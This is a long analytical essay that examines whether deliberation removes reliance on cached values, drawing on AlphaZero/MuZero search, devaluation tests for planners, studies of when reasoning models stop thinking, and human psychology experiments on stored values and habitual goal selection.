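| 10 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 8 |

Step 7 of the regress argument, that deliberation relocates the risk without removing it, is therefore false of leaf values when the model is accurate and the planner discounts later rewards. It is true of a rule that deletes options, at least if deliberation means looking further ahead. (Whether an agent could notice such a rule and drop it is a separate matter.)

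Some pruning is harmless. Stockfish's alpha-beta pruning, for example, cuts a branch only when another is provably at least as good, so the search still finds the best result. Stockfish also uses null-move pruning, which assumes that making some move is better than passing. This is usually true in chess, but in some positions every move makes things worse, and Stockfish uses simple heuristics to recognize them. The robot's 30% rule is more like null-move pruning because it rests on an assumption that held in the past but can fail.

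Given enough simulations, AlphaZero would try every legal move with a probability above zero, because the second term in the formula above grows with N for an untried move. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.001, and the search rates the best alternatives at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In MuZero an untried move starts with a Q of 0, so the second term alone has to reach about 0.6, which takes around 55,000 simulations. A program that stops after 800 would not try the move. More thinking can overcome a cached rule that postpones an option rather than removing it, but the amount required may be far beyond the planner's budget.

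Pruning also lets a planner look further ahead on the same budget. If five actions are available at each step, looking nine steps ahead means comparing 5⁹, or about 2 million, sequences. A planner that considers only the two most promising actions at each step can look 20 steps ahead while comparing about half as many. This reduces the largest error from leaf values from 3.9 to 1.2, but the planner now relies more on its stored judgement about which actions are promising. In this case, deliberation does shift dependence on cached results from the leaf values to that judgement, much as the regress argument predicts.

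Planners can do much worse when they search without a learned policy. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the usual search in trained MuZero agents with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and relies on leaf values alone. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, agents that tried each of the five actions once and took the one with the highest value did much worse than agents that followed their learned policy without searching. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that stored values are often badly wrong for states reached by actions the policy rarely takes, and that the policy had been steering the search away from these errors. Sikchi and colleagues keep their planner's choices close to a learned policy, because learning can become unstable if the planner acts one way while gathering experience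 and the stored values assume it acts another way.

### A devaluation test for planners

A devaluation test shows how much these stored quantities matter in practice. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for artificial agents. The agent first learns a task with two end points, worth 4 and 2. The experimenters then cut the worth of the first end point to 1. The agent can discover this only from starting positions so close to that end point that it cannot get away. Finally, the experimenters start the agent about midway between the two. An agent that recomputes everything should head for the second end point immediately, because it has already learned what both are worth.

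In a small grid world, a planner that learned a model and recalculated all its values from that model changed course without further experience. Another planner learned the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current state before each action, and it needed more experience before it changed course.

MuZero also fell short of an ideal planner on a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The score reflects how much extra training an agent needs, in thousands of steps, and an ideal planner scores 0. The best version of MuZero scored 2.24, against 7.30 for Sarsa, a standard method that stores values and has no model. Doubling MuZero's simulations from 50 to 100 per step made little difference, but the amount of random noise in its move probabilities mattered more. Raising the noise setting from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the score from 5.93 to 2.24, though at 0.4 it rose to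 4.35.

This roughly fits the analysis of pruning, since noise makes the search try actions that the learned policy would neglect, while extra simulations mostly follow the same proposals. The evidence is weak because the noise also affected what the agents experienced during training. Van Seijen and colleagues say they don't know exactly why MuZero fell short.

A learned model can also be out of date. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) ran the same kind of test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn models of their surroundings. Both failed to adapt when they trained on an ordinary memory of past experience, which still contained the old rewards. They adapted when the memory discarded outdated records from the area that had changed. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) likewise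 found that the regular versions of PlaNet and Dreamer failed the test. Looking further ahead would not have helped, because a planner with a false belief about rewards can calculate correctly and still head for the wrong place. Such an agent has an outdated belief about its goal and has not necessarily cached an instrumental value, but it could behave like an agent that has.

### How planning fills the caches

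AlphaZero's planning also produces the stored quantities that later planning depends on. During training, the program adjusts its network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a),

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the result of the game, v is the value that the network gave to a position in it, and π(a) is the share of simulations that the search devoted to move a. The first part of the formula pulls the network's values towards actual results. The second pulls its move probabilities towards the conclusions of the search. A judgement that took 800 simulations to reach gradually becomes the network's immediate response, and the next search builds on it.

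Hamrick and colleagues measured how much of MuZero's performance comes from this process. On eight tasks, they compared versions that used search at different stages, with random play scoring 0% and the full program 100%. A version that searched only one step ahead to train its network, and did not search to choose its actions, had a median score of 46.7%. Adding a deeper search raised the score to 68.5% if the search only provided training targets for the network, and to 66.7% if it only chose actions during training. Using it for both raised the score to 90.3%. Search after training added only the last ten points or so, which suggests that most of the benefit of planning was already stored in the network. Schrittwieser and colleagues similarly found that MuZero played Atari games well when it chose its actions from the learned policy alone.

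Bertsekas, by contrast, argues that AlphaZero plays well mainly because it looks ahead during the game, and that its learned policy is too inaccurate to use directly. The disagreement seems to be partly about which tasks matter. Hamrick and colleagues also found that search after training was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, but it helped only a little in most of their tasks.

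Hamrick and colleagues suggest that for tasks where search adds little, it may be sensible to save computing power by not searching after training. The resulting agent would have learned from a planner but would act entirely on stored results. If circumstances later changed, it could not recalculate the value of its actions. This is another way deliberation can leave the risk in place, since all of it happened before the change.

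It is less clear that more planning in training creates more cached instrumental value. A network like AlphaZero's can give a value to any position, however much search went into its training, so planning doesn't add to the number of stored values. Planning does help the network learn which moves bring rewards only much later. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero agents that trained with more simulations per move improved faster, and an otherwise similar agent that learned stored values without planning had a much lower final score. Planning therefore tends to make the caches more accurate, and an agent can reasonably rely on accurate caches as long as its circumstances stay the same.

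Learning from one's own estimates can also magnify errors. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates a bound for agents that alternate between estimating the value of their current policy and improving that policy. Their long-run loss can be as large as 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the error in the estimates, or 180 times when γ = 0.9. This is again a worst case, and successful programs evidently do far better.

Planning can refresh old caches as well as fill new ones. A version of MuZero called Reanalyze searches earlier games again with the latest network, so the network can learn from better conclusions about the same experience. With a limited amount of play on 57 Atari games, it achieved a median score of 731% of human performance, compared with 431% for the best earlier method that did not plan. But its training still uses the rewards recorded during play, so searching old games again would not by itself reveal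 that something has since stopped being rewarded.

### The microscope and the laser

An example from debates about AI safety shows why a planner might have to cache instrumental values to get anything done. An AI system is trying to invent a better microscope, and its planner finds that a smaller laser would make this possible. The system then has to treat the laser as worth having and plan how to get it, which may produce further subgoals.

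If the project fits within a single search, the planner doesn't need to store a value for the laser. It can follow a path through the laser to the microscope and assign value only to the microscope. But a months-long project may involve thousands of separate searches. A search over suppliers for a part will stop long before it reaches the microscope, so its leaf values have to reflect that getting the laser would be useful. Otherwise the planner has no basis for preferring one supplier to another.

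Suppose the microscope is worth 100 and having the laser raises the chance of building it from 0.2 to 0.7, so the laser is worth 50. Someone then cancels the microscope project, but the stored value of the laser stays at 50. In a search that stops when it reaches the laser, ten steps ahead, the laser is still worth 0.9¹⁰ × 50, or about 17, at the moment of choice. The system would give up anything worth less than that to get a laser it no longer needs. If the search ran 30 steps ahead, well past the point of having the laser, the stored value would add only about 2.

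A system that pursues the laser in this way treats it more like an end than the delivery robot treats its 30% rule. The system would plan around obstacles to get the laser, whereas the 30% rule only limits which routes the robot considers. So in planners like these, the stored values that most resemble ends are the ones that deeper lookahead weakens. The rules that remain shape the search, but the planner doesn't work towards them.

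One objection to the example is that a system with a good memory might handle new subgoals without changing its learned values. It could keep a note that it wants the laser for the microscope, and delete the note when the project ends. If it checked its notes, it would pass a devaluation test, because the note, unlike a bare value of 50, would include the reason for wanting the laser.

However, the notes might not stay separate from the learned values. If the system then trained on the results of its own planning, as AlphaZero does, and lasers often proved useful, its network would gradually learn to assign lasers a high value without any link to microscopes. The danger from extra planning in training therefore depends heavily on whether the training preserves the reasons for the planner's conclusions or only the conclusions.

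## How do language models settle whether and how long to reason?

AlphaZero's engineers fixed in advance how long it would think, whereas a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, largely learns this for itself. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its reasoning ends when it produces a marker that opens the answer. Training shapes the probability of that marker at every point, so how long the model deliberates depends on something it stored during training.

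Companies set some limits on how much a model reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5 sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and many providers let customers choose a level of effort. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, raising that setting from 25 to 100 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash increases its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but the model produces about 2.5 times as much text. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that higher settings often improve accuracy only slightly. At any setting, the model still has to determine how much to reason about each question.

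### What a reward for correct answers teaches

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Each answer then gets the score

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes the tokens in answers with positive scores more likely and those in answers with negative scores less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

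Every token in an answer gets the same score. If a correct answer reaches the solution in its 35th sentence and spends another 25 sentences checking it, the checking gets as much credit as the work that found the solution. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that this reinforces late checking when it is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. They found that correct answers repeated their conclusions slightly more often than wrong ones early in training. As they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, its accuracy rose, and it used more checking words both before and after the correct answer first appeared. But when they gave three existing reasoning models more training of the same kind, the reasoning became 2% to 9% shorter.

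A reward for correctness alone also puts, in effect, no penalty on thinking until the model reaches its maximum length. Up to that limit, an extra check that sometimes catches a mistake and never causes one always has a positive value of computation. Someone who pays for each token may call such checks overthinking, but the training rewarded them. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such rewards make overthinking habitual. In its example, Qwen3-4B used 853 tokens to answer whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger, while GPT-4o, which does not reason first, used 13.

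A simple way to discourage overlong reasoning is to subtract from the reward for each token. He, Zhou and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B in *To Think or Not to Think* (2026). The model's reasoning got shorter at first and then grew again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer. When they rewarded length instead, later increases in length tended to come with more repetition. Wei and colleagues had more success by editing the training examples. They cut off the reasoning in an answer soon after the solution appeared and gave the shortened version a higher score than the original. This reduced reasoning by 22% to 28% in three models and changed their average accuracy by less than a point, whereas an ordinary length penalty reduced reasoning by 2% to 6%.

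### A gate made of one token

In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a single token to choose between reasoning and answering directly, a method they call Root-token Policy Optimization (RPO). After the marker that opens the reasoning, the model produces either a single line break, after which it reasons, or a double one, which closes the reasoning so that it answers immediately. The line breaks are only labels, and arbitrary opening sentences worked about as well.

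The model first learns both formats from 40,000 correct solutions to maths problems, half of them with reasoning. It then writes 16 answers to each of about 1,000 maths questions, eight in each format. If D of the direct answers and R of the reasoned answers are correct, the rewards are

- (1 + 1/16) × D for answering directly
- R for reasoning.

Training standardizes these rewards much as GRPO does, but compares each one with the rewards for the same format across a batch of eight questions. It then adjusts only the probability of the first token. The rest of the output affects training only through whether the final answer is correct.

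Kim and colleagues intend this rule to favour whichever format gets more correct answers to a question, with a slight preference for brevity. But because rewards are standardized separately for each format, the rule can favour the less accurate one. Suppose that an average question in the batch gets four correct direct answers and six correct reasoned ones, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. On a question with seven correct direct answers and eight correct reasoned ones, answering directly scores (7 − 4)/2 = 1.5 and reasoning scores (8 − 6)/2 = 1. If the two tokens start out equally likely, training shifts the model towards answering directly, although reasoning did slightly better. The bonus of 1/16 has practically no effect, because multiplying every direct reward by the same factor leaves their standardized scores unchanged. The gate therefore learns where each format does unusually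 well, rather than how much reasoning would add, so it resembles the delivery robot's learned policy more than its learned value estimate.

The table below gives the results for Qwen3-8B on three sets of maths problems. AIME is a difficult American competition, and MATH500 is easier for these models. The last column gives the score calculated for a model that reasons equally often but on randomly chosen problems.

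| Benchmark | Always reasons | Never reasons | Share the gate sends to reasoning | Accuracy with the gate | Random choice, same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 96.6% | 84.1% | 25.0% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 25.4% | 56.4% | 52.9% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8% | 20.8% | 53.1% | 42.5% | 44.2% |

The gate chose reasoning about twice as often on AIME as on MATH500, so it responds to difficulty. But within each AIME set, it did no better than chance at picking the questions that needed reasoning. This comparison is rough, because each set has only 30 questions and the training slightly lowered the model's accuracy in both formats. Another model, Exaone4-1.2B, reasoned less often on the two harder AIME sets (21.9% and 23.3%) than on MATH500 (25.5%). Qwen3-8B produced 23% less text than when it always reasoned, but its average accuracy fell from 78.6% to 62.0%. RPO's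 advantage is that it takes about 2% of the training computation of AdaptThink, an earlier method that achieved better results on a smaller model.

Kim and colleagues then tested the gate on code and science without training it on either. Qwen3-8B scored 35.4% on coding problems, against 49.5% when it always reasoned, and 55.4% on graduate-level science questions, against 58.8%. It chose to reason on 61% of questions on average, and choosing at random at that rate would have done about as well. The larger Qwen3-32B reasoned on 87% of the coding problems and 98% of the science questions, and scored 4.7 points lower on coding and 1.2 points lower on science than when it always reasoned. Kim and colleagues say accuracy gains are not guaranteed in new domains because the best rule for when to reason differs between datasets. A rule that stores what worked in maths cannot allow for these differences.

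The model chooses whether to reason when it produces its first token, before it has written anything. It computes that choice in one pass through its network, using what training has stored there, so it doesn't deliberate about whether to deliberate. This is a clear case of a cached procedure ending the regress, as step 5 of the argument predicts. Engineers can still influence the choice by setting how probable the token for answering directly must be before the model may skip reasoning. Raising that threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 made Qwen3-8B reason on 60% of maths questions, up from 38%.

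Models without a purpose-built gate may also choose an action before they reason about it, and their reasoning can then partly follow from that choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. A simple classifier could predict the choice from a model's internal activity with high confidence, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity to push against the choice, the model deliberated for longer, and it changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new choice.

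### Stopping too late and stopping too early

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off after every step and made it answer, to find out how early it could have stopped. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 wrote an average of 372.5 steps, but the correct answer first appeared after about 30. In a third of cases, the model reached the correct answer and then finished with a wrong one. If it had always stopped at the first correct answer, its accuracy would have been 91.7% instead of 58.3%. On the science benchmark GPQA, further reasoning turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 22.1% of cases.

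No real model could achieve that 91.7%, because stopping at the right moment requires knowing the answer. Some of the early correct answers must also be luck. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random at each of ten steps would pick the right one at least once 94% of the time. Luck is a poorer explanation on AIME, where answers range from 0 to 999. In separate tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues found that spoiled answers were more common when the model had to produce its own answer than when it chose from a list, which also counts against pure guessing.

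A simple stopping rule didn't help much in those tests. Stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps cut the average reasoning from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The model also abandoned a correct answer in 18.4% of cases, up from 10.1%. Some of the removed steps had evidently helped the model recover from mistakes.

A model's internal activity can be a better guide. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS from that activity. On questions that mainly test recall, the classifiers could predict the answer long before another model could do so from the text. Stopping the reasoning when the classifiers were confident saved up to 80% of the tokens, with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions the saving was only 30%, because the answer became predictable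 more gradually. Changes of mind in the text occurred almost exclusively in responses where the classifiers' predictions also shifted substantially, so they probably reflected real reconsideration. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that a classifier may be able to read an answer from a model's activity before the model has committed to it.

Models can also stop reasoning too early. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports that models tend to write too much reasoning on simple problems and too little on complex ones. As problems get harder, the amount of reasoning rises at first and eventually falls, even when the model has plenty of tokens left. But it isn't clear that more reasoning would help with the hardest questions. A study by He and colleagues sorted questions by how often Qwen3 models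 solved them, and found that length mattered mainly for questions with success rates between 25% and 75%. Accuracy on these was highest when responses were about as long as a typical correct answer, and lower when they were much shorter or longer. Accuracy on the hardest questions was low at every length.

### Controllers from outside

If a model is bad at judging when to stop, another system could do it instead. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a small model to supervise a separate reasoning model, which they left unchanged. At the end of a paragraph, the controller reads the reasoning so far and chooses one of four actions: continue, reason more concisely, skip unnecessary steps, or stop and answer. It learns from a reward of

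- 1 + 0.5e if the final answer is correct
- −1 if it is wrong,

where e runs from 0 for the longest correct answer in a group to 1 for the shortest. Brevity therefore counts only among correct answers.

With this controller, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 improved its accuracy on four benchmarks from 53.3% to 59.0% while producing 47% less text. The controller also worked on models it had not trained with. Qwen3-14B improved from 71.0% to 74.1% and produced 54% less text, though a larger version of DeepSeek-R1 did not become more accurate.

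The controller takes over much of the reasoning model's decision about when to stop, but it adds a level to the system because it has a learned policy of its own. On the hardest MATH500 problems, it chose "continue" 0.6% of the time before training and 77.2% afterwards. Its policy depends heavily on the reward. When Wen and colleagues doubled the weight on brevity, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 30.7%, below the 50.0% that the reasoning model achieved without a controller. Nothing in the system checks whether the controller is intervening too often, so the regress still ends in a cached procedure, which is now in the controller.

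Wen and colleagues also had larger general-purpose models choose the actions, without special training. Four of them, including GPT-5.6-Luna, reduced the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 to between 30.0% and 36.7%, although they improved its score on GPQA. A small model with the right training did better here, so being good at reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about when another model should stop. This fits the practical case for step 5, that capable agents will mostly rely on learned rules to decide when to stop deliberating.

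Controllers can also inherit the habits they are meant to correct. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how difficult a problem is at each step from the model's internal activity, and makes words that introduce second thoughts less likely when the estimate is low. The estimate was fitted to the amount of reasoning the model went on to write, so if a model routinely writes 800 tokens checking a problem it has already solved, the estimator will learn to treat that stage as difficult. The method still shortened reasoning on MATH500 by 18.7% in one model without reducing accuracy, so the controller inherits the habit only partly.

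A separate controller has practical advantages because engineers can retrain or replace it without changing the reasoning model and can record each action it takes. They also have to choose its reward and when it may intervene, so people ultimately settle some of the questions about deliberation.

### Mistake or habit?

A model that reasons for too long may overestimate the value of further reasoning, or it may continue out of habit even when it has information that more reasoning won't help. These two causes can produce the same behavior. A test to separate them would resemble the devaluation test, with reasoning in place of lever pressing.

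In the closest experiment, *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven reasoning models sets of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, with one token budget per set. In one version, each question was worth a random number of points between 1 and 15, which the models could see, and the aim was to maximize the total score. A model that weighed the value of its thinking should have spent more of its budget on questions that were worth more points and that it could solve with little effort.

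The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. The correlation between a question's points and the reasoning it received was 0.00 in 5-question exams and 0.11 in 20-question exams. In the longer exams, later questions received much less reasoning (the correlation with position was −0.48), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made a substantial attempt at only 23% of the questions. Telling the models to plan their budget made them spread their reasoning more evenly, but they still largely ignored the points.

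This looks more like a stored policy than a stored estimate of value, because an estimate should have responded to the points. But the experiment doesn't show that the habit persisted when the model had the information to choose better. Even a one-point question was worth something, and a model that can't predict how many tokens a question will take can't determine which questions are worth attempting. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict this and to skip questions that weren't worth attempting. Their scores under tight budgets improved, in one case more than fivefold compared with the best alternative on the same model. At least part of the problem is therefore a lack of skill at judging which questions to attempt.

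The survey by Hu and colleagues contains stronger hints of habit. It cites findings that models sometimes resume reasoning after being told to answer directly, or discard a correct answer they were given and start thinking again. It also cites evidence that models' internal activity carries information about whether an answer is correct, but that models don't reliably use this information to decide when to stop. However, a model has no guarantee that an answer it is given is right, so checking it may be sensible. And information that a researcher can extract from one part of a network may not reach the process that produces the stopping marker. In that case, the model would be failing to use the information, rather than using it and continuing anyway.

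The data can show that these gates are badly calibrated and that some respond weakly to the stakes, but not yet that a model keeps reasoning when it knows that doing so is not worthwhile. A better test would subtract points for every extra token, and would first confirm that the model can correctly state that its answer is settled and that more reasoning would lower its score. If the model kept reasoning anyway, a wrong estimate of the benefit would no longer be a good explanation. Even that result would not show whether the model has come to pursue reasoning for its own sake or merely fails to interrupt a habit.

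## Do cached values steer what people deliberate about?

Someone deciding what to cook tonight could consider thousands of dishes but usually considers only a few. Whatever picks those few has settled much of the decision before any weighing begins. In AlphaZero, learned move probabilities guide which moves the program considers, and engineers can read them off. Psychologists can't do the same with a person's stored values, so they have adapted the devaluation test. They create a situation in which an old value is irrelevant, make sure people know this, and test whether the value still influences what they consider as well as what they choose.

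### Dinner after dental surgery

*Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 3,972 people. In the first, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose something to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected immediately, and rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it in general and on how good it would be under the doctor's restrictions.

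The two ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07), so the researchers could separate their effects. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were above the midpoint in general value and 13% were below it, while 49% were above the midpoint in value for the situation and 33% were below it. But people relied on the situation when they chose among these foods. Of the chosen foods, 85% were above the midpoint in value for the situation, and general value had no clear effect on the choice. The same pattern appeared when participants imagined cooking for a friend on crutches and not eating any of the food themselves.

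In the third experiment, general liking was about three times as strong a predictor of which foods came to mind as how often participants said they ate them. This suggests that people weren't simply thinking of foods they ate often.

Food is an awkward example for the regress argument, because the argument is about means and people enjoy eating for its own sake. The next three experiments used months instead. Participants made 132 choices between pairs of months, each worth a fixed number of points from 1 to 12 that counted towards a cash bonus. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and earned more for a later letter (May is the best answer). The researchers stressed to participants that the old points had nothing to do with the new question, but months that had been worth more still came to mind more often. On the fitted trend, the odds of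 thinking of a 12-point month were roughly 25% to 40% higher than for a 1-point month. Once a month had come to mind, its old points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it.

This effect is small. The lowest-scoring months also came to mind slightly more often than the trend predicts. In a seventh experiment, with 1,787 people after exclusions, half the participants lost points for each month instead of gaining them. Stored value affected which months came to mind after gains, but had no detectable effect after losses. Morris and colleagues suggest that only values learned from gains may guide thought, or that a separate tendency to remember large numbers may have cancelled out the effect.

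In the eighth experiment, some participants said which dinner they would most want, and others said which they would least want. People looking for a bad dinner were over six times as likely to think of a food they liked as people looking for a good dinner were to think of one they disliked. If stored value were just a search term, people should be able to reverse it, as a car buyer can search for cars either above or below $20,000. However, people may know more dishes they like than they dislike. A final experiment with months avoided this problem, but only one of its two rounds of data collection gave a significant result. All nine experiments also rely on people's memory of what they considered.

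### How many options are worth considering?

Morris and colleagues also simulated an agent that repeatedly chooses from 1,000 options. It can look up the stored value of every option instantly, but working out what an option is worth on this occasion takes 1 unit of time, and acting takes 25. The agent has 1,025 units in total, enough to evaluate every option and act once, or to act 41 times on stored values alone.

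The best way to choose depends on how well stored values predict present ones. If the correlation is perfect, the agent should always follow its stored values. At correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the agent did best when it evaluated between 2 and 12 options with high stored values and chose the best of them. Evaluating every option was never the best approach.

The table shows rough figures calculated from this set-up for a correlation of 0.5. Worth is measured in standard deviations, and an average option is worth 0.

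| What the agent evaluates before acting | Number of actions | Average worth of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it takes the option with the highest stored value | 41 | 1.62 | 66 |
| The five options with the highest stored values | 34 | 2.44 | 83 |
| Five options picked at random | 34 | 1.16 | 39 |
| All 1,000 options | 1 | 3.24 | 3 |

The agent does worse deliberating about random candidates than not deliberating at all, so deliberation is useful here only because stored values direct it. This supports the practical case for step 5 of the regress argument. The case is weaker for important decisions with few alternatives, because evaluating every option is nearly as good as using a shortlist when there are only 20 and acting takes a long time.

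Stored values in people also seem less rigid than the delivery robot's 30% rule. In a preliminary study, people reported considering more options when they had more time, so a low stored value seems to make an option slower to come to mind without ruling it out. Most people in the dental-surgery experiment found a suitable dinner, but we can't tell from the data how many would have chosen something better if they had thought of it.

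### Goals chosen by habit

Stored values may also determine which goals people plan for. Someone who has usually been rewarded for extra work might choose catching up on work as the goal for a free evening, without considering any others, and then plan the evening skilfully. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, propose that people often select a goal by habit, which takes little computation, and then plan how to achieve it in their present circumstances.

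They tested this with a game in which each round offers two of four possible moves. Two of the moves usually lead to a blue state and the other two to a red one, so a player's move shows which state they are aiming for. Every move also has the same small chance of leading to a green state instead. A reward in the green state is therefore no evidence about which move is better, and a perfect planner would ignore it. A simple habit would make the player repeat the exact move that came before the reward.

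The players did neither. If they aimed for blue, landed on green and received a reward, they became more likely to aim for blue again, even when this required the other move that leads to blue. The reward apparently raised the stored value of the goal, and the players then planned how to reach it.

This comes closer to terminalization than the other human experiments, because people plan how to reach the thing that has a stored value. Like the system in the earlier example that wants a laser for a microscope, they can adapt their means to a goal they haven't re-evaluated. But the blue state was still a way of earning rewards, and a stored value that rises after a reward can presumably fall after disappointments. Researchers could test for terminalization by removing the payoffs from the blue state, telling the players, and seeing whether they still plan how to get there.

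### How far ahead people plan

People may also use stored values as leaf values, which are estimates of how good the states are where planning stops. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*. In their game, a first choice leads to one of two middle states, and a second choice leads to one of four end states. Each choice has its usual result 70% of the time. Only one end state contains a reward, which moves about every five rounds.

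The unusual results can distinguish different strategies. When a player has just found the reward, whether they should repeat their first choice depends on how far ahead they plan.

| Strategy | When the player repeats the first choice after a reward |
|---|---|
| Plan both steps | If both choices had their usual results, or both had their unusual ones |
| Plan one step, then use stored values | If the first choice had its usual result |
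| Use stored values only | Always |

A player who plans one step ahead returns to the middle state that came before the reward, because its stored value has risen. They don't work out which end state they are likely to reach from there.

The experiment had 30 participants, half of whom had two seconds for each choice and half 0.7 seconds. In both groups, the model that best explained first choices combined full planning with planning one step and then using stored values, and had no component that used stored values alone. The group with less time planned less fully and, in the fitted model, relied more on stored values. In the raw choices, this greater reliance appeared only after rewarded rounds. People who relied more on stored values for the first choice also tended to do so for the second.

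The externally imposed time limit partly determined how far ahead people planned. But people with two seconds still sometimes used stored values, so something else also influenced how far they planned. Keramati and colleagues call this a covert internal decision and leave open how people make it. If people discount later rewards, as some machine planners do, time pressure should also make errors in their stored values matter more.

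The results also conflict with a simple version of habitual goal selection. If players aimed again for whichever state they had aimed for before a reward, they would always repeat their first choice, as if they were using only stored values. Keramati and colleagues therefore argue that Cushman and Morris's model cannot explain these results. The games differ, so people may select goals by habit in one and use stored values as leaf values in the other. Stored values do not seem to enter human deliberation always at the same point.

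### Can people learn when to plan?

In these experiments, stored values attach to foods, months or states of a game. The regress argument also depends on meta-heuristics, which concern deliberation itself. *Habits of thought* (Morris, 2022) explores the idea that reward might train mental operations the same way it trains actions.

In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn how much to plan. Each round of their game starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship flies to a red planet and the other to a purple planet, and the planets' payoffs gradually change. A player who plans can use a good result on the red planet when choosing from either pair. A player who relies on habit learns about each ship separately, so a good result with one ship doesn't change how they value the other ship that flies to the same planet.

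The experiment had two groups, with 140 students in total. In 125 training rounds, one group saw the pair of ships change 80% of the time, which makes planning more useful, and the other saw the same pair repeat 80% of the time. Nobody told them about this difference. Both groups then played 125 identical test rounds, in which the pair changed half the time. The researchers modelled each ship's value to a player as

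w × (planned value) + (1 − w) × (habitual value),

and estimated w from the player's choices in the test rounds. It averaged 0.79 in the group that had seen frequent changes and 0.67 in the other group. Since both groups now faced the same conditions, the difference must have carried over from training.

Held and colleagues also expected the group that had seen frequent changes to be better at applying a result from one pair of ships to the other pair, but they found no such difference in the raw choices. The evidence for learned planning therefore depends on the fitted model, and the difference in w is moderate compared with the variation between individuals.

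Even if the difference is real, it might not reflect a meta-heuristic. The group that saw the same pairs repeat was also more likely to stick with a ship regardless of the reward. Held and colleagues suggest that repetition may encourage habits and that frequent changes may prevent them from forming. In that case, training could have changed players' attachment to particular ships without teaching them when to plan. Testing players on a new game without those ships would help to separate the two explanations.

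Earlier experiments in this tradition found that people, unlike the reasoning models that Fan and colleagues tested, plan more when rewards are larger. This makes it more plausible that people have a stored estimate of what planning is worth, not just a stored policy.

### A rule that no longer pays

In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of rewarding a mental rule last after the rewards stop. Their 86 participants watched a field of moving coloured shapes and had to judge its main colour, shape or direction of movement. A symbol on the screen showed which of these three rules to apply. For each participant, one rule earned a reward for 85% of correct answers, and each of the other two for 15%. After almost 600 trials and a six-minute break, participants did another 192 trials, knowing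 that they could no longer earn anything.

After rewards stopped, participants were still better at applying the rule that had earned high rewards. They responded 1.7% faster than with the other rules, and their odds of answering correctly were 15% higher, compared with 19% higher while rewards were available. They had practised all three rules equally often, so extra practice doesn't explain the difference.

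The researchers also predicted that rewarding a rule would make people less flexible. If the rewarded rule had become a rigid habit, people should have found another rule harder to apply when it alternated with the rewarded rule than with an unrewarded one. While rewards were available, people were about 1.5% slower in this situation but no less accurate. After the rewards stopped, the rewarded rule kept its advantage, but alternating with it made no detectable difference to people's speed or accuracy on the other rules. People were also no slower to switch away from the rewarded rule than to switch between the other two.

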